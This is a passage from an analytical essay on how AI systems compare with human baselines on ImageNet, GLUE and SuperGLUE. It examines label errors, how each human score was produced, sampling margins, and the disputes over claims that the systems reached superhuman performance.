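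The other 378 errors were real. The panel judged about 40% of them major, meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong. One example was calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 major errors that at least three of four leading models had made. The best of the other models they tried on this set got 42 of the 68 right.

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used a program to sort the errors of 962 models and found that a smaller share of errors were severe in the more accurate models.

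### How many labels are wrong

Estimates of the share of wrong labels have risen as people have looked more closely. The contest organisers' check in 2014 put it at 0.3% of the test photographs. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, put it at 6% or more of the validation set. The latest and most thorough check, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), used seven trained annotators, who saw suggestions from AI models as they worked. It found that about 12% of the 50,000 validation labels are wrong, a third of the photographs should have several labels, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

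Some of the categories are themselves flawed. Ecologists examined the 269 categories of wild animals for *Bugs in the Data* (2022) and found that 11.5% were not clearly defined and 11.9% overlapped with others. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes a "tiger cat" category that contains striped house cats, South American wild cats and actual tigers. It also compares earlier attempts to correct the labels. 57% of the validation photographs had been checked in more than one study, but only 33% of the whole validation set had the same labels in every study that reviewed them.

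Wrong labels now distort the top of the ranking. By Volkov and colleagues' figures, 48,114 photographs show at least one of the 1,000 categories, and the original label is wrong for 4,150 of them. A system that always named something in the photograph could therefore score at most 91.4% on the original labels. EVA-02, the top model on a widely used leaderboard, scores 91.3%, yet by the new labels it is wrong on 8.6% of the photographs. Both can be true only if it often repeats the original labels' mistakes. Their breakdown implies that it gave the same wrong answer as the original label on at least 1,360 photographs, about a third of the 4,150. A careful person would lose points on most of these photographs. The model most likely repeats the mistakes because its training photographs contain them too.

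Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found a similar effect among the hardest photographs. Of those that all 66 ImageNet-trained models got wrong, 61% have a wrong label. On ImageNetV2 the share is 67%. Because most of these photographs are mislabeled, the models' failures on them are usually not evidence of a human advantage.

### Models against trained people now

Vasudevan and colleagues made the most direct comparison since 2020. They used their corrected labels to rescore Labeler E's answers to the 1,000 original photographs, then compared the result with those of ViT-3B and Greedy Soups, two leading models of 2022.

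| Multi-label accuracy | All | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Labeler E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

Both models scored higher than the best labeler. Greedy Soups led by 1.2 points, or 12 photographs, and a rough significance test gives a p-value of about 0.06. ViT-3B led by only four photographs, which could easily be chance. All of the models' advantage came from photographs of animals. On objects, Labeler E was still ahead of Greedy Soups by about one photograph.

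The corrections may have slightly favoured the models. The panel reviewed the photographs that the two models had got wrong and threw out nearly half of ViT-3B's apparent errors. It did not review Labeler E's errors on other photographs in this way. But the other four labelers had all scored lower than E on the original photographs, so Greedy Soups had a wider lead over a typical labeler than over E.

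On this evidence, the best specialised models have been at least level with the best trained labeler on ImageNet's original photographs since 2022, seven years after the first announcements, and ahead on animals. The comparison is less settled on ImageNetV2, where Labeler E led the best model by 7 points in 2020, because the 2022 comparison with a person covered only the original photographs. Models have improved a great deal since 2020, so the gap may have closed, but only a new comparison on corrected labels would show whether it has.

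In the tests by Volkov and colleagues, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 described each photograph in its own words, and a program matched the description to the nearest category. It scored 77.6% on the new labels, well below the 91.4% of the specialised model EVA-02. Neither score is comparable with Labeler E's 97.4%, which comes from different labels and a different set of photographs. The seven annotators can't be scored for a human comparison either, because they wrote the new labels.

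The annotators' work shows that trained people make many mistakes when labelling on this scale. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues selected difficult photographs on which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, disagreed with their trained annotators. The annotators reviewed these photographs without knowing which answer came from the model, and in about half of the cases they adopted its answer or added it to their own.

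## GLUE, 2018 to 2019: crowdworkers trained on 20 examples

The crowdworkers behind GLUE's human score had 20 practice examples per task, far less preparation than Andrej Karpathy had for the ImageNet test. Nangia and Bowman reported the workers' score as 87.1 out of 100 and called it a "conservative estimate" of human performance. When they were writing, on 24 May 2019, the best AI system had scored 83.9. A newer version of the same system passed 87.1 thirteen days later.

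### Nine tasks and one average

The table gives scores for the crowdworkers, Google's language model BERT, and MT-DNN (which Nangia and Bowman call BigBird), the Microsoft system that led in May 2019. For tasks with two measures, the table shows their average, which GLUE also uses to compute its overall score.

| Task | Training examples | People | BERT | MT-DNN, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 8,500 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
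| Is the film review favourable? (SST-2) | 67,000 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
| Do two news sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 3,700 | 83.6 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 7,000 | 92.7 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| Are two Quora questions duplicates? (QQP) | 364,000 | 70.0 | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? (MNLI) | 393,000 | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
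| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 108,000 | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 2,500 | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 |
| What does the pronoun refer to? (WNLI) | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| **Average** | | **87.1** | **80.5** | **83.9** |

Most of these scores are percentages of correct answers. The grammar score is a correlation with the reference labels, multiplied by 100, so uninformed guessing gets 0. The average weights all tasks equally, so the pronoun task, with 146 test items, counts as much as the Quora task, with 391,000.

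GLUE came out in April 2018 without a human score for any of its nine tasks. Wang and colleagues had tested people only on a separate diagnostic set of sentence pairs that tested features such as double negation. Six language-processing researchers labelled 100 examples from this set and scored 0.80 on average, where 1 is perfect.

When GLUE launched, the best systems scored about 70 on the main tasks, so a human score may not have seemed urgent. BERT reached 80.5 in October 2018. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, Bowman and a doctoral student added human scores to the GLUE website in February 2019. Their paper followed in May, about a year after GLUE's launch.

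### Twenty practice examples and five votes

Nangia and Bowman hired workers through Hybrid, a platform similar to Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For each task, a worker read short instructions and then labelled the practice examples, five to a page. A button on the page showed the correct answers and marked the worker's mistakes in red. Practice paid $7.60 an hour on average and the main task paid $17.

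Workers needed 65% on the practice examples to continue. Someone guessing at random would pass about 13% of the time on a task with two possible answers. Workers could also press the button and then change their answers, which the platform couldn't prevent. Nangia and Bowman chose this low threshold to encourage a reasonable effort, and didn't treat the practice round as a serious filter.

The main round used 500 random test items per task, or 145 for the pronoun task. Five workers labelled each item, and their majority vote became the human answer. On the similarity task, where workers gave ratings, Nangia and Bowman took the mean. On the task with three possible answers, about 2% of items ended in a tie, and they chose whichever tied answer was more common in the development data.

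By a rough calculation, samples of this size give the 87.1 average a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus one point. This does not account for any difference that other workers or instructions would have made.

### The Quora questions

The crowdworkers outscored MT-DNN on six tasks and trailed it on three. They fell behind the systems by far the most on Quora question pairs, where the task is to say whether two questions mean the same thing. Their accuracy was 80.4%, against 89.3% for BERT, and their F1 score was 59.5, against BERT's 72.1.

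F1 ignores the pairs that both the test-taker and the answer key call different, which are the easy majority, and concentrates on the duplicates:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of pairs marked as duplicates in both the test-taker's answers and the key, $FP$ the number marked only in the test-taker's answers, and $FN$ the number marked only in the key. An accuracy of 80.4% on 500 pairs means that 98 of the workers' answers differed from the key. Given those 98 differences, an F1 of 59.5 implies that only about 72 pairs were marked as duplicates in both.

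The labels explain a good deal of this disagreement about whether two short English questions mean the same thing. Nangia and Bowman print 25 random examples. Asking how to prepare for a job interview is labeled the same as asking how to prepare for a first job interview, and asking about affordable resorts in Goa the same as asking about affordable and safe beach resorts there. But asking which European countries offer Indians mostly free university education is labeled different from asking which countries offer Indian students free education. Each label is defensible on its own, but it's hard to see what rule would produce all of them. Nangia and Bowman had no access to the instructions used to create the dataset, and they found it difficult to write concise ones that matched the labels.

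The workers therefore had to infer Quora's rule from 20 examples, because their employers could not state it, while BERT had 364,000 examples to learn it from.

Some of the labels look wrong. *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (Sharma, Graesser and colleagues, 2019), which Nangia co-wrote, gives the example of "What bird is this?" and "What is this bird?", which the dataset labels as different. Sharma and colleagues also found that their best model was one of the simplest, a network that adds up the words of each question and ignores their order. It got 83.4% right on Quora's public training data, which has a different mix of labels from the GLUE test, so the figure can't be compared directly with the workers' 80.4%. Still, if a system that can't tell "man bites dog" from "dog bites man" does this well, a high score on the task is weak evidence of understanding.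 When Sharma and colleagues made sure that no question appeared in both the training and the test data, their networks lost about 10 points.

### Items on which all five workers agreed

Nangia and Bowman checked whether unclear instructions had lowered the human scores. They kept only the items on which all five workers gave the same answer. This should remove items that the instructions didn't cover, but it also removes items that are hard for anyone. To separate the two effects, they had BERT scored on the same items. BERT had learned the labelling rules from data, so its score should rise only because the hard items were gone.

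The human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7 and BERT's from 80.5 to 83.5, so the human lead grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Nangia and Bowman take the large human gains on the Quora and news-paraphrase tasks as a sign that imprecise guidelines had lowered the workers' scores.

The filter selects items by how people answered. If even one worker makes a mistake, the item is dropped, so the remaining items are mostly ones that people find easy. Five raters who are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors would all agree on about a third of the items, and they would be right on 99.9% of those, even if the instructions were perfectly clear. The filter gives BERT no comparable advantage. A fairer test would also measure how much BERT's score rises on items where five separately trained copies of it agree. The 93.7 is a poor estimate of what better-instructed people would score on the whole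 test.

The Quora result on this subset is more informative, because keeping only the pairs on which all five workers agreed should favor the workers, yet BERT still scored higher. The workers matched the label on 89.4% of these pairs, and BERT matched it on 92.5%. If five people independently give the same answer about the meaning of two questions, and that answer differs from the label more than a tenth of the time, they are probably following a different rule from the one behind the labels, so more workers per item wouldn't have helped.

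### BERT with fewer examples

The second check reduced BERT's training data. BERT scored 75.8 with no more than 5,000 examples per task, 70.7 with 1,000, and 68.5 with 500, which is 18.6 points below the workers' score.

On the Quora task, BERT needed between 1,000 and 5,000 examples to match the score people reached with 20 examples and a page of instructions. On MNLI, the largest task, its score fell from about 86% to 62% when it had only 500 examples. The exception was the question-answering task, where it lost just 7 points. Nangia and Bowman suggest this is partly because the task's sentences come from Wikipedia, which was already in BERT's general training data.

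A comparison between two of the full tasks supports the same conclusion. MNLI and RTE both require judging whether one text follows from another, and people do about equally well on them. BERT scored 16 points lower on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, compared with MNLI's 393,000. MT-DNN, whose RTE component was also trained on the MNLI examples, made up most of the difference.

This is good evidence that BERT's high scores depended on a large supply of labelled examples. The comparison is still unequal, because the workers had decades of experience with English and could read an explanation of the labels, whereas BERT had to infer the task from the examples alone. The result also doesn't show how much people would improve with more practice, because Nangia and Bowman didn't give any workers 500 examples. They say only that more training might have helped people learn the subtler label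 definitions.

### Linguists and crowdworkers on grammar

In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018), five linguistics PhD students judged 200 sentences from the grammar task. Their majority vote scored 71.3, compared with 66.4 for the crowdworkers' majority vote. Nangia and Bowman take the difference as a further sign that their estimate is conservative.

It is a weaker sign than it looks. One group judged 200 sentences and the other 500, so the margin of error on the difference is roughly eight points. The groups also answered different questions. The students judged whether a sentence was acceptable, while the crowdworkers were told that someone had spoken the sentence and were asked to decide whether that person was a native speaker of English. The two questions usually have the same answer, but a linguist's example can be grammatical and still sound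 unlike anything a native speaker would say.

Taking a majority vote raised the students' score by only 1.6 points, from an average of 69.7 for each student alone. A typical student therefore scored higher than a panel of five crowdworkers. The students agreed with one another far more than with the answer key, and their majority contradicted 13% of the labels. Warstadt and colleagues attribute up to two of those 13 percentage points to errors in scanning the original books and articles, and the rest to missing context or to differences of dialect between the students and the few dozen linguists who wrote the sentences. Any score on this task therefore partly measures whether the test-taker shares those linguists' dialect.

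### A panel of novices

Nangia and Bowman are right that trained people could probably beat 87.1. The Quora labels are the best reason to think so, because they follow a rule that nobody can write down and that people can learn only through practice. But 87.1 is also higher than a typical crowdworker would have scored, because it is based on the workers' combined vote, which will have corrected some individual mistakes. In the SuperGLUE paper, Wang and colleagues describe the systems that beat it as having passed "the level of non-expert humans", which sounds like one ordinary person's score.

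Nangia and Bowman don't report the workers' individual scores, so the gain from voting is unknown. The students' 1.6 points suggest it was small on the grammar task, but it may have been larger on a task like RTE, where errors are more likely to come from careless reading than from disagreement about the rule.

SuperGLUE later reused both the RTE task and its human score. In one RTE item, the task is to judge whether the statement that Christopher Reeve had an accident follows from a text reporting that Dana Reeve, the actor's widow, has died of lung cancer. He did have an accident, but the text doesn't imply it, so the correct answer is no. The workers' majority answer was correct on 468 of 500 RTE items (93.6%), with a margin of error of about two points. RTE combines four older datasets, and agreement among their original annotators ranged from 80% to 97%. A panel of novices could hardly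 score much higher than 93.6% on labels of such mixed quality.

### June and July 2019

Microsoft announced that MT-DNN had reached 87.6 on 6 June 2019, and carefully described the system as having passed "the conservative estimate for human performance on GLUE".

Most of the improvement came from the pronoun task. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Before Microsoft's new method, no system on the leaderboard had done better than always giving the more common answer, which scores 65.1%. The workers' score of 95.9% showed that the task wasn't broken, although several research teams had suggested that it must be. Microsoft's method raised the systems' best score to 89.0% by comparing the pronoun with each noun it might refer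 to and measuring how well they matched in meaning.

That is 35 more correct answers out of 146. Because all nine tasks count equally, those answers raised the GLUE average by 2.7 points, out of a total rise of 3.7. The half-point lead over people was equivalent to interpreting about seven more pronouns correctly.

By early July another system, XLNet, had scored 88.4. *RoBERTa* (2019) reports a score of 88.5 on 25 July for a retrained version of BERT. These entries combined several networks, and RoBERTa used five to seven per task. They were compared with a panel of people, which is a more even match than on ImageNet in 2015, when six networks were compared with one person.

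The leading systems had an easier version of the question-answering task than the workers did. The workers saw one question and one sentence at a time and had to say whether the sentence contained the answer. The systems compared several candidate sentences and picked the best, which the *RoBERTa* paper acknowledges "significantly simplifies the task". A single RoBERTa network that judged each pair separately got 94.7% on the development data, while the combined system that ranked candidates got 98.9% on the test data. Even if ranking explains all of that difference, it added only about half a point to the GLUE average.

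XLNet scored higher than people on only four of the nine tasks: the Quora questions, the news paraphrases, question answering and grammar. Its overall lead depended heavily on which tasks were averaged. The Quora row uses an assumed F1 of about 74 for both XLNet and the June version of MT-DNN, close to the scores of the systems that came just after them.

| Tasks in the average | People | MT-DNN, May | MT-DNN, June | XLNet, July |
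|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 87.1 | 83.9 | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| Without the pronoun task | 85.9 | 86.2 | 87.4 | 88.2 |
| Without the Quora task | 89.2 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 89.2 |

MT-DNN was already slightly ahead of people in May if the pronoun task is left out, although Nangia and Bowman reported that month that people were winning. Without the Quora task, MT-DNN hadn't caught up by June, and XLNet had only drawn level in July. Leaving out either task favours the side that did badly on it, but the case for leaving out the Quora task is better, because people showed that they could do the pronoun task, and nobody could tell them how to do the Quora one. On that view, the July systems had matched a panel of novices but not beaten it.

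*State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark* reports scores of 89.7 for Google's T5 and 89.9 for Microsoft's SMART, two later systems. Without the Quora task, T5 averages 90.6, well above the workers' 89.2. T5 scored slightly below the workers on RTE (92.5%) and on pronouns (93.2%), but the gaps are small enough to be chance. On grammar, its 70.8 beat the crowdworkers' score and fell just short of the linguistics students' majority vote. By October 2019, five systems had passed the human score, according to Quanta Magazine.

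None of them came close to human performance on the diagnostic set. The best score was 0.42 in July, and T5 later reached 0.53. The six researchers had averaged 0.80 in 2018. They were specialists and labelled only 100 examples, but the gap is too wide for sampling error to explain. Bowman told Quanta that BERT had "really learned something substantial about language" but that GLUE offered many shortcuts, which a system could pick up from patterns in the training data.

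## SuperGLUE, 2019 to 2021: human scores made in different ways

By July 2019 AI systems had passed the crowdworkers' score on GLUE, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the benchmark could no longer measure progress. They built SuperGLUE to replace it, and this time they published human scores for every task at the start, averaging 89.8. Their best system, a version of BERT with extra training on related datasets (BERT++), scored 71.5. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human average by less than a tenth of a point at the end of December 2020.

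SuperGLUE's human score of 89.8 is an average of eight scores from five research projects, so it doesn't describe any one group of people. Some projects scored a panel's vote, while others scored each person separately.

### Choosing the tasks

Wang and colleagues asked other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 suggestions. They ruled out many because of restrictive licences or complicated formats, then tried the rest on BERT and on people. They dropped a task if people found it too hard without extensive training, or if BERT already did too well.

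On three of the rejected tasks, BERT did at least as well as the crowdworkers. It scored 67.2 against their 66.7 at spotting insincere Quora questions, and 91.9% against their 84% at recognising paraphrases among sentences with rearranged words. BERT's ratings of how distressed a message's writer was had a correlation of 0.55 with the reference labels, compared with 0.35 for the workers' ratings. Wang and colleagues call these human scores "admittedly conservative" and point out that the scores depend on clear instructions and on the workers' effort and ability.

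Leaving such tasks out was sensible for a benchmark meant to give developers a target, but it meant that SuperGLUE included only tasks where lightly trained people were ahead of systems in 2019. The benchmark can show how quickly systems caught up on those tasks, but it is weak evidence of how people and systems compare on language tasks in general. The screening also favoured people slightly, because a task was more likely to be included if a lucky sample had raised its human score.

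### How each human score was made

| Task | Who answered | Test items they answered | How their answers became a score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer to the question yes or no? (BoolQ) | Crowdworkers, up to 30 practice examples | 100 of 3,245 | Majority of five | 89.0 |
| How sure is the speaker that a statement is true? (CB) | Crowdworkers, up to 30 practice examples | About 100 of 250 | Majority of five | 95.8 F1, 98.9% correct |
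| Which cause or effect is more plausible? (COPA) | Crowdworkers, up to 30 practice examples | 100 of 500 | Majority of five | 100 |
| Does the pronoun refer to this noun? (WSC) | Crowdworkers, up to 30 practice examples | All 146 | Majority of five | 100 |
| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | GLUE's crowdworkers, 20 practice examples | 500 of about 3,000 | Majority of five | 93.6 |
| Which of the listed answers are true? (MultiRC) | Four native English speakers | Part of the test | Average of four decisions, with a cut-off | 81.8 F1, 51.9% exact match |
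| Which name is missing from the sentence? (ReCoRD) | Crowdworkers | All 10,000 | One person's answer per item | 91.7 F1, 91.3% exact match |
| Does the word mean the same in both sentences? (WiC) | Four people without a dictionary | About 350 of 1,400 | Average of four separate scores | 80.0 |

Wang and colleagues measured the first four themselves. Workers labelled practice examples and checked each answer against the correct one. They could go on to the test only if they completed at least five examples and scored at or above the median for all workers. This excluded roughly the weaker half, whereas GLUE workers had needed only 65% correct.

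Some of the published sample sizes are wrong or unclear. The SuperGLUE paper lists 300 test items for RTE, which can't be right because the GLUE workers had already answered 500. Declerck and colleagues give the total as 3,000. They count WSC among the tasks with a 100-item sample, but according to the SuperGLUE paper's appendix, WSC was an exception and workers answered the full test.

The human accuracy of 98.9% on CB can't come from exactly 100 items, because it would then be a whole-number percentage. It fits one mistake in about 90 items, perhaps because some items had no majority answer and were left out. F1 on this task gives equal weight to three classes, one of which is rare, so a single mistake in the rare class would be enough to lower F1 to 95.8.

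The perfect WSC score also depended on the set-up. On GLUE's differently worded version of the same pronoun task, the majority vote of five crowdworkers scored 95.9.

### People scored one at a time

WiC tests whether a system can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bed" in a sentence about a river and in one about sleeping. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) gave four people 100 items each, with 50 items shared between two of them. That makes about 350 different items, although Declerck and colleagues count 300. The four scored 79%, 79%, 80% and 82%, and their average became the human score. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados call it an estimate of the upper bound of human performance, but also write that access to dictionary definitions would have raised it substantially.

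A majority vote would probably have raised WiC's human score too. Two people who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 68% of yes-or-no items. The two people who answered the same WiC items agreed on 80% of them, which suggests that about half of each person's mistakes were on items the other also missed. If everyone misses the same hard items and makes independent errors on the rest, that overlap implies that a majority vote of five people would be right about 90% of the time. This estimate rests on only fifty items, but it suggests that the score would have been several points higher if Wang and colleagues had measured it as they measured BoolQ's.

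ReCoRD also scored people individually, but on items that other people had already answered correctly. The test-taker reads a news story and fills in a name missing from another sentence about it. To build the dataset, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) generated 770,000 items automatically and discarded the 68% that a reading-comprehension system of the time could answer. They then paid 2,257 crowd workers to check the rest, and the workers matched the reference answer on only about half. An item entered the test if two workers in a row answered it correctly, and the human score comes from one more answer to each item.

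Both filters widened the gap between people and machines. In 2018, people scored 91.7 and machines scored 46.7. On most of the items that people still got wrong, they had narrowed the choices but couldn't settle on one name, often because choosing between two equally plausible names required specific background knowledge.

### Passing 89.8

RoBERTa, the retrained version of BERT, raised the best SuperGLUE score to 84.6 in 2019. By that October, Google's T5 had come within a point of the human average. T5 treats every task as turning one piece of text into another, and its largest version had 11 billion parameters, the internal values a model adjusts during training. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports a score of 88.9 and describes it as nearly matching human performance. But the paper's task scores average 89.3, the figure the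 leaderboard showed for T5 in January 2021.

The T5 paper qualifies its result in two ways. T5 beat people by a wide margin on MultiRC and ReCoRD, and the paper suggests that the scoring methods for these two tasks "may be biased towards machine-made predictions". It also notes that people had perfect scores on COPA and WSC, where T5 was five or six points behind.

DeBERTa came next, with 1.5 billion parameters, about a seventh as many as T5 (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020). (The first author is Pengcheng He, not the Kaiming He of the ImageNet papers.) BERT combines each word's meaning and position into a single list of numbers, while DeBERTa keeps them in two lists so that it can weigh meaning and distance separately when calculating how much one word matters to another. The words "deep" and "learning", for example, are more closely connected when they are next to each other than when they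 are in different sentences.

A single DeBERTa model scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020. Google's T5 + Meena reached 90.2 on 5 January 2021, and a combination of several DeBERTa models reached 90.3 the next day. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, says Google was the first to beat the human score, but He and colleagues date Microsoft's single model a week earlier.

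Microsoft (2021) announced the result on 6 January, writing in the headline that DeBERTa "surpasses human performance". Microsoft called the combined model's half-point lead "a decent margin" and the result "an important milestone toward general AI". It also said the model was "by no means" at a human level of language understanding, because people can use what they have learned elsewhere to solve a new task with few or no examples.

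That qualification matters, but it concerns the model, not the human score. When Microsoft's MT-DNN passed the human score on GLUE in June 2019, the company had called that score a conservative estimate. In its SuperGLUE announcement, Microsoft gave no such warning and didn't explain where the human score of 89.8 came from. Google had published even less and, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, hadn't yet explained how it had improved T5.

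The table compares the systems with people on each task. For tasks with two measures, the figure is their average, as in the official SuperGLUE score.

| Task | People | BERT++ (2019) | T5 (2019) | T5 + Meena (2021) | DeBERTa, combined (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 79.0 | 91.2 | 91.3 | 90.4 |
| CB | 97.4 | 87.6 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| COPA | 100 | 73.8 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 98.4 |
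| MultiRC | 66.9 | 47.1 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 71.7 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 79.0 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 69.5 | 76.9 | 77.9 | 77.5 |
| WSC | 100 | 64.3 | 93.8 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| **Average** | **89.8** | **71.5** | **89.3** | **90.2** | **90.3** |
| **Average without MultiRC** | **93.1** | **75.0** | **91.2** | **92.3** | **92.3** |

### A lead smaller than one BoolQ question

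The BoolQ panel answered 89 of its 100 questions correctly. The margin of error, by the usual formula for a proportion, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{100}} \approx 0.061$$

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 83% to 95%. T5, T5 + Meena and DeBERTa all scored between 90% and 92% on this task, well inside that interval. DeBERTa's margin of error is about one percentage point, because it answered all 3,245 questions.

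SuperGLUE weights its eight tasks equally, so each question in the human BoolQ sample counts for an eighth of a point on the overall average. Before rounding, the single DeBERTa model led people by 0.09 points. If the panel had answered one more BoolQ question correctly, people would still have been ahead of that model on 29 December. With four more correct answers, they would have tied the combined model.

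Sampling error on BoolQ, RTE and WiC alone gives the human average a margin of about 0.9 points either way, which is larger than any of the systems' leads. How the human scores were made matters about as much. The combined model's half-point lead equals four points on a single task, so a human WiC score of 84% instead of 80% would have cancelled it, and a majority vote could plausibly have added that much.

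People still beat the combined DeBERTa model on five of the eight tasks (CB, COPA, RTE, WiC and WSC), but most of these leads are also too small to mean much. On RTE, people led by 0.4 points, or two items in their sample of 500. The most reliable human lead is on WSC, where the workers' vote was right on all 146 items and DeBERTa got six wrong. DeBERTa's lead over individual crowdworkers on ReCoRD is secure, since both answered all 10,000 items.

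### MultiRC decides the order

The difference between people and DeBERTa is by far the largest on MultiRC. Each item has a paragraph, a question and a list of possible answers, any number of which may be true. In one item, a girl's sick friend comes to the party after all, and the question is whether the friend recovered. "Yes", "Yes, she recovered" and "Yes, she was at Susan's party" all count as true.

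F1 on this task measures performance on the separate answers. Under exact match, a test-taker gets credit for a question only by judging every answer on its list correctly. A person who judges each answer correctly 88% of the time, with independent errors, would get a five-answer question entirely right only 53% of the time. The human scores were 81.8 for F1 and 51.9% for exact match, compared with DeBERTa's 88.2 and 63.7%.

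Averaging the two measures gives people 66.9 and DeBERTa 76.0. Without this one task, the overall averages become

$$\text{People: } \frac{8 \times 89.79 - 66.85}{7} \approx 93.1 \qquad \text{DeBERTa: } \frac{8 \times 90.29 - 75.95}{7} \approx 92.3$$

Removing MultiRC turns the system's half-point lead into a human lead of 0.7 points. No other task's removal reverses the order. For the single DeBERTa model, keeping MultiRC but counting only its F1 score is enough to put people ahead by a quarter of a point.

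Removing the task on which people did worst is bound to raise their average, so the recalculation needs an independent reason to distrust the MultiRC score. The paper that introduced the dataset, *Looking Beyond the Surface* (2018), gives one. Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues obtained the human score by hiring four native speakers through Mechanical Turk, averaging their decisions on each answer and applying a cut-off. In an earlier pilot, the researchers' own judgments of the possible answers had agreed 98% of the time with those of the crowdworkers who were checking the dataset. Someone who judged 98% of individual answers correctly would get about 90% of five-answer questions completely right, but the human score was 52%.

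The pilot was small, and it measured agreement between two groups rather than agreement with the final labels. Still, it suggests that careful readers mostly judge these answers the same way, and that the score of 81.8 reflects the conditions in which four people worked more than how well people can read. The T5 paper may also be right about the scoring method. A system trained on thousands of examples can learn how the answer key treats a partly correct answer, which a person has to guess.

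On this evidence, the best systems of January 2021 had matched SuperGLUE's human average, and which side was ahead depended on one doubtful score, the one for MultiRC. Later systems were ahead even without MultiRC. Declerck and colleagues' 2023 paper lists the five systems then at the top of the leaderboard, with one measure per task. Leaving out MultiRC, the top system, VEGA v2, averages 93.6 on their figures and people average 92.9. That lead is still within the human margin of error, and none of the five had reached the human score on WiC.

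### The gain over the systems of 2019

DeBERTa's improvement over BERT++ doesn't depend on any human score, because both systems took the same tests and were marked with the same answer keys. The combined DeBERTa model scored 18.8 points higher on average, or 17.4 without MultiRC. It gained at least eight points on every task, more than sampling error could explain even on the smallest tests.

The largest gain was on WSC. In 2019 BERT++ scored slightly lower than it would have by always giving the more common answer, while DeBERTa later scored 95.9%. On COPA, which has only 400 training examples, the error rate fell from 26% to under 2%. Wang and colleagues had picked these tasks partly because they expected the gaps to be hard to close, but developers closed most of the distance in under two years.

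Samuel Bowman, who helped create GLUE and SuperGLUE, told VentureBeat in January 2021 that the achievement reflected real innovations in machine learning, including models that learn from unlabelled text. Two years earlier, the datasets had been among the hardest of their kind freely available. Bowman saw "no reason to believe that SuperGLUE will be able to detect further progress" beyond a small remaining margin, and no successor was planned for the near future.

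## The dispute over superhuman claims in language understanding, 2021 to 2026

In 2023, the human baseline ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, 23rd on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Declerck and colleagues argued that year that these rankings don't show that the systems understand language better than people, because the benchmarks put people at a disadvantage and favored the systems.

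### Different items and different pay

For Declerck and colleagues, the most glaring problem is that people and systems answered different items, since on most tasks people saw only a sample of the test. But if the human items are a random sample of the systems' items, the sampling makes the human score less precise without biasing the comparison towards either side. That is a good reason to dismiss a half-point lead, but not a ten-point one.

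Pay also varied. Crowdworkers on ReCoRD, the task of filling in a missing name, earned an average of $3.60 an hour. SQuAD's workers earned $9 to $10.50, RTE's earned $17, and those hired by SuperGLUE's creators earned $23.75. The rate for MultiRC, the task with several true answers, is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may explain some of the weak human results, including what they call an 18.2% human error rate on MultiRC. That figure is 100 minus an F1 score, which isn't an error rate.

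Badly paid workers probably take less care, but nobody varied the pay on these tasks to measure the effect. The BoolQ workers were among the best paid, but their majority vote scored 89.0, below the five leading systems of 2023, which scored 90.5 to 92.4.

The benchmark builders published so little about their annotators that readers can't tell whether a low human score comes from a hard task or careless annotation.

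### Wrong labels and predictable labels

Declerck and colleagues also read through the SuperGLUE data and printed items whose reference labels they considered wrong or ambiguous. One MultiRC passage explains that the force needed to move an object depends on its mass. The question asks what causes changes in motion, and the key marks "Mass of the object" as true but "The object's mass" as false, so anyone who answers consistently gets one of the two wrong.

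One RTE item is ambiguous rather than wrong. According to the text, most Pacific countries have very few women in parliament, and according to the answer key, it follows that "Women are poorly represented in parliament." Declerck and colleagues object that a fact about the Pacific doesn't support a claim about parliaments in general. A reader who assumes that both sentences are about the Pacific would agree with the key.

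Some of Declerck and colleagues' objections are weaker. In one CB item, a speaker says "I don't think they should abolish it", and the answer key marks "they should abolish it" as contradicted. They object that not believing something doesn't make it false. But the task in CB is to judge what the speaker is committed to, and on that reading the label is reasonable. They also say that such items confuse people, yet the crowdworkers' majority vote matched the CB labels 98.9% of the time.

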